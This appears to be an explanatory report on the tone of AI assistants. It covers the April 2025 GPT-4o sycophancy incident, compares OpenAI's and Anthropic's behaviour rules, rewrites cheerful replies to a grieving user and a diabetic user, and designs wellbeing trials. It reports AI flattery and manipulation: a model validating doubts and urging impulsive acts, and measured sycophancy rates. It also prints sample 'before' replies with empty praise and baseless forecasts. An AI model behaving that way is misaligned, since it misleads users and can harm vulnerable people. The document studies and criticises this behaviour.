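| User settings | People get what they ask for | A first impression becomes permanent |

OpenAI used two of these in a hurry in April 2025. Its GPT-4o update combined several training changes, including fresher data and better use of feedback and memory, that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

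OpenAI's checks before release didn't include a specific test for sycophancy, and the expert testers who had doubts about the model didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. After the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday, which quickly reduced much of the damage. It began restoring the older model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said it will treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good.

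The episode illustrates the typical failure of training, in which a change meant to improve one thing alters another. It also shows why companies like system prompts, which can correct a tone overnight and state exceptions in ordinary language ("if the user mentions a death, don't use exclamation marks"). But a system prompt covers up a trained habit without removing it. Tests by Ibrahim and colleagues, and by Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, also showed that written instructions affect accuracy unevenly.

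Steering has the opposite fault. In Kirk and colleagues' simulations, steered models barely changed their manner when users asked them to. That suited an experiment in which people had to keep the same version for a month, but in a product, a grieving user who asked the assistant to stop being so chirpy might get another chirpy reply. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of the big AI companies don't normally have.

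For most organisations, a system prompt is the best place to start because mistakes are easy to undo. Fine-tuning makes sense if the tone keeps slipping in long conversations. The training examples should then include the exceptions, because a model trained only on friendly replies to routine questions has no examples of how to give bad news.

Whatever the method, the tone needs rechecking whenever the underlying model changes, and companies don't always change it for everyone at once. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reprints a notice from 29 October 2026 about an update to make GPT-6 more concise and less flattering in ChatGPT. The update applied to people on the free and cheapest plans and to those who weren't signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only in the model that takes over when they reach their message limit, so the tone could change for them at that point.

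### The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic have written

Developers of the leading assistants publish documents describing how their models should behave. A company that builds on one of these models inherits its intended behavior, and anyone judging an assistant can compare its replies with the document. The table compares OpenAI's Model Spec, last revised on 29 October 2026, with Anthropic's constitution.

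| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | The model is objective by default and doesn't guess what the user wants to hear | Claude doesn't flatter, and avoids even white lies |
| Warmth | Style adapts to what people prefer | Care for people is part of Claude's character |
| Wellbeing | The model acts with care and strengthens people's ability to decide for themselves | Claude gives weight to people's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic |

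The two companies largely agree on flattery. In February 2025, OpenAI wanted its model to be a "firm sounding board" rather than a "sponge that doles out praise", as The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that under the present rule, the model may argue for one side if a user or developer asks it to, but shouldn't assume they want this because it would please them. For example, a user may ask for a one-sided pep talk before an interview, but the model shouldn't give her one just because she sounds hopeful.

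The difference is greater on warmth. OpenAI has retired most of its detailed guidance on style. In his commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets that the changes removed kindness and played down a section called "Love humanity", and argues that these were never just matters of style. He also sees a growing contrast between OpenAI's rules for action and Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

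Both approaches have drawbacks. If style follows preference, a user who likes flattery could get a lot of warmth and enthusiasm, with only the rule about objectivity to stop it from turning into false praise. A user who wants a plain tool may find warmth hard to switch off if it is part of the model's character. OpenAI's approach fits the first two controls, where taste is a good guide. Anthropic's has an advantage in situations that no written exception covers, since a model that has learned to care about the person may recognize that a joke is out of place.

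On wellbeing, OpenAI and Anthropic both want to avoid two opposite mistakes. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", and equally against one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but she decides whether to send it. In its constitution, Anthropic similarly wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because they get real value. Claude may give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting people's real-world ties, which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

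Written rules are poor evidence of what a model does. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' rules, gives the example of the flattering GPT-4o, which OpenAI released when its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. In OpenAI's own tests, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s out of 100 for compliance with the Spec. According to figures that the programmer Willison quoted on his blog in May 2026, Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations in which people wanted guidance about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, though it did better in general. People also tend to bring strong feelings and only one side of the story to these two topics, so a company should test exceptions to its default tone there first.

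### How far to follow users' choices

Letting users choose an assistant's tone is an attractive alternative to arguing over the default. Tastes differ, and adults are entitled to theirs. Shi, Fang and colleagues also found that people rated an AI's support above a human's only if they had wanted to talk to an AI. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised more personalisation (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*).

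Users' preferences about tone can change. In the month-long trial, the warm models lost most of their early lead in engagement, partly because people grew to like the cold ones. Someone who picks "warmer" on her first day is choosing when that lead is largest. Daily personal chats also moved people towards preferring an AI to a human for such conversations. So what a company's users prefer after a year is partly a result of the tone it gave them.

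This doesn't justify ignoring what people want. A person whose tastes have changed still has tastes, and a company that overrules them "for her own good" needs much better evidence than anyone has about the effects of tone on wellbeing. The sensible response is to make the choice better informed and easier to revise:

- Let users set warmth and enthusiasm as they like, and keep forecasts and agreement tied to the evidence at every setting.
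- When they choose, show each style replying to a sad message as well as a happy one.
- Ask again after about a month of use, with the other styles on display.
- Keep the exceptions active whatever the setting.

The last of these will sometimes conflict with an explicit choice. For example, a user might select maximum enthusiasm and, three months later, write that her mother has died. She almost certainly had ordinary messages in mind when she chose that setting, so the assistant should drop the enthusiasm. If she then asks it to keep joking because the jokes are helping, it should, because she has made this choice knowing the situation.

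Inferred preferences deserve less weight than stated ones. KIberblick explains that under the October 2026 Model Spec, a request made in one context doesn't become a lasting preference unless the user says so, and an inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. For example, "Hype me up, I'm on in five minutes" applies only to those five minutes. If the assistant stores it as a lasting preference, it may use the same upbeat tone when the user asks about a lump.

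### Two replies rewritten

In the first example, a distressed user writes: "Dad moved into a care home last month. I cry in the car after every visit. I feel like I've abandoned him." The table goes through a cheerful reply sentence by sentence.

| Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You're such a caring person!" | "I'm sorry. Leaving him there sounds very hard, and it makes sense that you cry afterwards." | General praise clashes with how she sees herself at the moment. The new sentences respond to what she said. |
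| "You haven't abandoned him at all, he's in the best possible place!" | (removed) | The assistant knows nothing about the home, and she hasn't asked for its opinion. The new reply doesn't agree that she abandoned him either. |
| "Before long you'll both be happier than ever!" | (removed) | Nobody can know this. |
| "Why not treat yourself to a relaxing bath tonight?" | "Would you like to talk about the visits, or work on something practical, like what to ask the staff about how he's settling in?" | A question finds out what help she wants, and both options take the problem seriously. |

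The new reply contains no encouragement, and some readers will find that too bleak, but the assistant can still offer some later. Suppose she answers that she drives out to see him every Sunday, and asks whether the assistant thinks she has abandoned him. The assistant can then write, "You've gone to see him every Sunday since he moved. That isn't abandoning him, though I can see why driving away feels like it." This is close in meaning to the sentence that the rewrite removed, but now she has asked for the assistant's view, and the reply is based on something she did.

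The second example is a disappointing test result. A user with type 2 diabetes writes: "Three months without sugar and my HbA1c only went from 7.4% to 7.2%. Is that good?" HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months.

| Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Great job, your number is going down!" | "It's a small drop for three months of effort, and it may not be a real one. Results can differ by 0.2 points from one test to the next even when nothing has changed." | The cheerful version presents possible noise as success. The new one answers her question first, and recognises the effort without guessing how she feels. |
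| "All your hard work is paying off!" | "7.2% is also still a little above 7%, which many adults with type 2 diabetes aim to stay below. Your own target may be different." | One small change can't show that the diet worked. The old reply also left out the bad news. |
| "Keep it up and you'll hit your goal in no time!" | "It's worth asking your doctor what your target is and whether your treatment should change." | The forecast had no basis, and it might have led her to put off an appointment. |
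| (nothing) | "Sugar is only part of the picture, because bread, rice and potatoes raise blood sugar too. If you tell me what you eat on a normal day, I can look for the biggest sources." | This is the hopeful part. It is true, it explains why her effort may have had little effect, and she can act on it. |

The rewritten reply is about four times as long as the original, mostly because the original contained almost no information. If she has asked for short answers, the assistant can keep the first two sentences, the one about her target and the suggestion to see her doctor, and offer the rest. The opening shouldn't go back to "Great job", since a reader in a hurry may stop there.

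## Measuring whether a tone improves wellbeing

To find out whether a tone improves wellbeing, a company has to assign it to users at random, use validated questionnaires and wait at least a month. The figures it already collects don't measure wellbeing. The effects of tone are probably so small that a convincing trial needs thousands of people, and even then harm to a minority may not show in the average.

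### Ratings, time and positive words

A thumbs-up records how one reply struck a user who chose to rate it. Higher ratings can even accompany worse wellbeing. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed their emotions with the model initially rated it 3.9 points more likeable than people who debated policy with it, but ended up with slightly worse emotional health.

Time spent with an assistant is an ambiguous measure of wellbeing, because a user who stays for an hour may be enjoying herself, be stuck, or have few other people to talk to. If more time counts as better, an assistant that solves her problem in two minutes scores worse than one that takes an hour. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) found that the heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence and felt they socialised less. Long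 use may not have caused this, but the association is a good reason not to count extra hours as a benefit.

Counting positive words in users' messages may overstate their wellbeing, though it seems more objective, because people's tone tends to drift towards the chatbot's. A cheerful assistant may get cheerful messages from users who feel no better.

Phang and colleagues used a more sophisticated method, with 25 classifiers in which a language model checks for signs such as loneliness in the user's messages or pet names in the assistant's. The results agreed to some extent with users' survey answers, but the researchers had checked each classifier against only a small set of examples. In part of the analysis, they flagged a whole conversation if any message in it triggered the classifier. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, that rule will falsely flag about 5% of five-message conversations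 and 40% of fifty-message ones. Phang and colleagues adjusted for this in a further analysis. Without such an adjustment, a tone that only made people chat for longer would seem to have changed their feelings.

### Why daily users report more depression

Combining usage data with a good questionnaire still doesn't show whether a tone improves wellbeing. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025, about 10% of whom used AI at least daily. Of these daily users, 32.0% had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. Daily users' odds were still 29% higher after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, income, education and similar differences. Social media use didn't explain the link. When the researchers separated personal use from use for work or school, only personal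 use was associated with more symptoms.

The same figures could also mean that low mood leads people to use AI. Of the people with at least moderate symptoms, 12.5% used AI daily, compared with 9.6% of the others. If people who feel low turn to AI slightly more often, perhaps because they are awake at night with nobody to talk to, a survey would find this pattern even if AI had no effect on their mood. Something else, such as losing a job, may also both depress people and give them more reason to use AI. Adjustment accounts only for differences that researchers have measured, and Perlis and colleagues say they couldn't rule out others, such as existing psychiatric diagnoses. They write that their results fit all these explanations equally well.

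In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, the same team (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) tried to get closer to cause and effect by using earlier waves of the survey to imitate a randomised trial. They compared the later symptoms of people who used AI several times a week or more with those of people who used it less. On a 27-point depression scale, the change in score was 0.18 points better for the frequent users, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 points better to 0.59 points worse. In a passage quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *US study finds no link between AI use and depression*, the team says that earlier findings may have come from confounding, meaning other differences between the groups.

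The second study is better evidence about causation, but only 16% of the original participants returned for the follow-up. If people whom AI had harmed were less likely to return, the study would have undercounted them.

An overall average can also hide differences between kinds of use. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no link between total AI use and depressive symptoms. But students who used AI to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, while those who used it for writing help or companionship had slightly more.

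None of these studies measured the assistant's tone. A company that compared users who chose a cheerful setting with users who chose a plain one would face the same difficulty, because people who are already happy may be more likely to choose the cheerful one.

### Questionnaires and the changes that matter

Four questionnaires cover most of what a trial of tone needs to measure.

| Questionnaire | What it asks about | Range | Change that matters to one person |
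|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 | Good spirits, calm, energy, rest and interest in life | 0 to 100 (higher is better) | About 10 points |
| PHQ-9 | Nine symptoms of depression | 0 to 27 (higher is worse) | About 4 points on average |
| GAD-7 | Seven symptoms of anxiety | 0 to 21 (higher is worse) | About 3 points on average |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | Companionship and closeness to others | 20 to 80 (higher is lonelier) | Unclear |

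The first three cover the previous two weeks. Per Bech of the Psychiatric Centre North Zealand in Denmark developed the WHO-5 in the 1990s. People rate five statements, such as "I woke up feeling fresh and rested", from 0 ("at no time") to 5 ("all of the time"). Multiplying the total by four gives a score out of 100. According to WHO (2024), a score below 50 suggests poor wellbeing and a need for further assessment. The questionnaire is free for non-commercial use, but a company testing a product may need permission. A systematic review, *The WHO-5 Well-Being Index*, concluded that the questionnaire is valid as an outcome measure in clinical trials.

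*Psychometric evaluation and updated community norms of the WHO-5 well-being index* (2025) reports an average score of about 68 and a standard deviation of about 23 in a representative sample of 2,515 German adults. An effect (d) of 0.2 is therefore about 4.6 points, less than half the 10-point change that *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being* counts as clinically relevant. But that threshold applies to individuals. An average gain of one point could mean that everyone gained one point, which nobody would notice, or that one person in ten gained ten points.

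On the PHQ-9, people rate how often they have had each symptom, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). A total of 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression. In *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*, Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues (2021) compared changes in 1,122 patients' scores with whether the patients said they felt better, to find out how large a change matters. The improvement at which a patient had an even chance of saying they felt better averaged 3.7 points on the PHQ-9 and 3.3 on the GAD-7, but patients with severe depression needed up to 14 points on the PHQ-9. Psychological therapy services in England use stricter thresholds of 6 points on the PHQ-9 and 4 on the GAD-7.

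*How much change is enough?* (Kounali, Button and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a reduction of about 20% matters to people with moderate symptoms, but that people with mild symptoms are unlikely to notice a benefit of that size. The average PHQ-9 score in the US survey was only 6.4, which means many users of an assistant have little room to improve. The WHO-5 is therefore a better main outcome for a trial in the general public, with the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 included mainly to detect harm.

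The UCLA Loneliness Scale has 20 questions, such as "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" It is worth including because an assistant could make people more cheerful while taking the place of their friends. It is less clear how large a change to look for. *Predictors and moderators of outcome of ICBT for loneliness* counts a drop of just under 3 points on a nine-question version as a reliable improvement, which means it is probably not measurement error, but not necessarily that people would care about it. A review for the UK government, *Research on the measurement of loneliness* (2025), found no evidence on which loneliness scale best detects change, although longer scales are generally better at it.

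These outcomes overlap but are not interchangeable. In the German sample, WHO-5 scores correlated at −0.64 with symptoms of depression and −0.54 with loneliness. A trial should measure all of them but name one in advance as the main outcome, so that the company can't pick whichever improved.

### Designing a trial of tone

To test whether an upbeat tone is better for people than a warm but plain one, a company should randomly assign consenting users to one of the two and change nothing else. Changing only the tone is difficult because a model told to be cheerful may also write shorter answers, give more praise or make rosier forecasts.

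One solution is to produce each reply in two steps. The model first drafts a plain answer, then rewrites it in the assigned tone. An automated check rejects any rewrite that changes the facts, forecasts or advice. Both groups' replies should go through the rewriting step, so that any errors it introduces affect both. Human raters can then rate a sample to confirm that only the intended trait differs.

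Conversations will still diverge, because a user may answer a cheerful message differently from a plain one. This divergence is part of the effect of tone, so the company shouldn't try to remove it. Optimism about outcomes needs a separate experiment, because adding a forecast to a message changes its content.

#### Before and during the trial

Participants should fill in the questionnaires, along with a measure of self-esteem, before their first conversation. This makes the final comparison more precise and identifies vulnerable people before the tone can affect their answers.

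The trial should run for at least four weeks. Because the WHO-5 covers the previous two weeks, people who answered it after one week would partly be describing life before the trial. Four weeks also gives the novelty time to wear off.

The company should try to collect final answers from everyone, including people who stopped using the assistant, and analyse them in their original groups. Suppose an upbeat tone has no effect on wellbeing but drives away the unhappiest 10% of users, who average 30 on the WHO-5. The other 90% average 72, so the whole group averages about 68. If the company surveys only those who stayed, the tone will seem to have raised wellbeing by 4 points, almost as much as a typical happiness exercise does.

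The company should preregister a few subgroups and the result it expects in each. Obvious candidates are people with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, people with low self-esteem and people with high anxiety. If it tests ten independent subgroups in which the tone has no effect, it has a 40% chance of at least one false positive.

#### After the trial

Participants should fill out a final set of questionnaires about a month after they lose access to the assigned tone. If an improvement disappears, the tone may still have been worthwhile, since people can keep using an assistant indefinitely. If the upbeat group's wellbeing falls below the plain group's, people may have come to depend on the tone.

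#### When to stop

The trial needs one set of stopping rules for individuals and another for the trial as a whole. The last PHQ-9 question is about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. The company shouldn't ask it unless someone is ready to read the answers and respond the same day.

A large rise in the total score should also prompt a check-in and an offer to leave the assigned tone, and 6 points is a reasonable threshold. In one of the trials that Bauer-Staeb and colleagues analysed, the scores of patients who felt "a lot worse" had risen by about 5 to 7 points on average, although there were only 15 to 17 such patients at each visit.

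Some people will reach that trigger whatever the tone. If PHQ-9 scores vary as much as in the US survey, and scores a month apart correlate at 0.7, very roughly one person in eight will have a rise of 6 points or more through chance and ordinary ups and downs. An independent committee should therefore compare the two groups at fixed dates, and stop the trial if the number of people reaching the trigger is higher in the upbeat group by a margin set in advance.

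### How many people a trial needs

With n people in each group, the typical error in d is about √(2/n). For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true effect must be about 2.8 times that error (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power), which gives the 15.7/d² rule:

n ≈ 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Adjusting for baseline scores reduces the number of people the trial needs, because those scores account for much of the variation in final scores. If baseline and final scores have a correlation of r, the trial needs 1 − r² times as many people as it would without the adjustment. With a correlation of 0.7, that is 0.51, or about half.

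| True effect (d) | Points on the WHO-5 | People per group | With a baseline correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.6 | 390 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 1,570 | 800 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 6,280 | 3,200 |

A correlation of 0.7 is plausible, since *Hikikomori in the Middle East* cites one of 0.71 between older people's repeated scores on the UCLA scale. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the required sample by only a quarter. The company also has to allow for dropouts. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 89% of participants finished, so a similar trial should recruit about 12% more people than the table lists.

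The top row is probably too optimistic for a trial of tone, because an effect of 0.2 is about what a deliberate happiness exercise achieves. A trial with 200 people per group would probably miss any benefit of cheerful wording.

### How an average can hide harm

Suppose an upbeat tone raises wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations for 85% of users and lowers it by 0.20 for the other 15%. The average effect is:

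0.85 × 0.05 − 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.0125

Detecting this average effect would take about 100,000 people per group. Almost any real trial would show no significant difference, and researchers who ran one large enough to show a difference would conclude that the tone was slightly beneficial. Comparing the spread of scores wouldn't help either, because the mixture of gains and losses would widen it by less than half a percent.

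The harm is much easier to detect if the company studies the vulnerable 15% separately. Among these users the effect is −0.20, so 390 people per group are enough, or 200 if the company has good baseline scores for them. Finding 390 per group would mean screening about 5,200 ordinary users in total, which is far more practical than recruiting 200,000.

This depends on identifying the right people. If only half of those selected by the screening questionnaire are vulnerable, the average effect among them shrinks to −0.075, and the trial needs about 2,800 selected people per group. Research on self-esteem, depression and anxiety suggests whom to screen for, but nobody has shown that these traits predict which users an upbeat assistant harms.

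Researchers can instead use an algorithm to search for vulnerable groups. In their imitation trial, Perlis and colleagues used causal forests, which repeatedly divide people by their characteristics to find where an effect differs. They found no significant variation, but with 3,109 people they could easily have missed a small group. They say they can't rule out harm to vulnerable people.

In this example, most users gain about one point on the WHO-5, while a minority who may already be struggling lose nearly five. Even a company that knew these effects exactly would have to decide whether that tradeoff was acceptable. A higher average doesn't by itself make it acceptable, particularly if the company could give the minority a plainer tone.

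### Showing that a tone makes no difference

*Equivalence testing* provides a way to conclude that any effect is too small to matter, which a non-significant result can't show by itself.

The company chooses a margin, the smallest effect it would care about, such as 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. It tests whether the true effect is above −0.1 and whether it is below 0.1. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the company can treat the tones as equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

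Kirk and colleagues' result for emotional health would pass easily, since even its 95% interval runs only from −0.05 to 0.05. The result of the imitation trial by Perlis and colleagues would pass with a margin of one point on the PHQ-9, but not with half a point. A company must therefore choose its margin before seeing the data. Otherwise, it can pick one that its result satisfies.

If the true effect is zero, the number of people needed per group for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence is about 17.1 divided by the square of the margin. That is about 1,700 for a margin of 0.1 and 6,900 for 0.05, though adjusting for baseline scores could reduce these numbers. An effect of 0.02 could still matter across hundreds of millions of users, and ruling it out would take about 43,000 people per group. Only the largest AI companies could run such a trial, and an effect that small would matter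 most for them.

A tone can be equivalent on average and still harm some users. The tone in the earlier example, with an average effect of 0.0125, would pass an equivalence test with any of these margins if the trial were large enough. The company therefore needs to test equivalence separately in the groups it is worried about.

### Benchmarks and simulated users

Trials are slow, so researchers have started to build automated tests of how assistants affect people. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), simulated teenagers and adults hold six-turn conversations with an assistant. A language model judges whether the assistant showed certain beneficial behaviours and avoided harmful ones.

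This kind of benchmark scores the assistant's behaviour and doesn't measure users' wellbeing. The scores are related to wellbeing if its list of good behaviours is right, but whether an upbeat tone belongs on that list is disputed. A benchmark that rewarded encouragement would, by definition, rate an upbeat assistant highly. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues plan to have experts check some of the conversations, which would test whether the judging model's ratings match the experts'. The experts could still be wrong about what helps users over a month.

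*SimAI* (2026) compared its simulations with people more directly. It had 30 people talk to simulated help-seekers and rate them from 1 to 5 on qualities such as authenticity and resemblance to typical help-seeking. A high rating would mean that a simulated person is convincing to talk to, but not that she reacts to a cheerful reply as a real person would. Language models playing ordinary people also tend to write more positively than people do, so simulated users may be too easy to cheer up.

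*SimulatorArena* (2025) compares the ratings that assistants get in conversations with simulated users and with real ones. The ratings cover how the conversation feels and how well the assistant completes a task, such as helping to write a document. The paper also checks whether language models acting as raters favour their own output. Comparing simulated users with real ones is the right kind of check, but even perfect agreement would only show that simulations can predict users' ratings, which are a poor guide to wellbeing.

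A wellbeing benchmark needs to predict the results of trials in which real people used different versions of an assistant. Researchers could start with the five models from Kirk and colleagues' trial. Warm and cold versions left people with the same emotional health after a month, so a benchmark that scored the warm ones much higher on wellbeing would have failed. Five models from one trial aren't enough to validate a benchmark, and researchers would also need trials in which some versions left people better off than others.

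Until then, simulated users are most useful before a trial. A company with ten candidate tones can try them all on simulated users, discard those that lead the assistant to celebrate a symptom of illness or ignore a death, and then test the best two on people.
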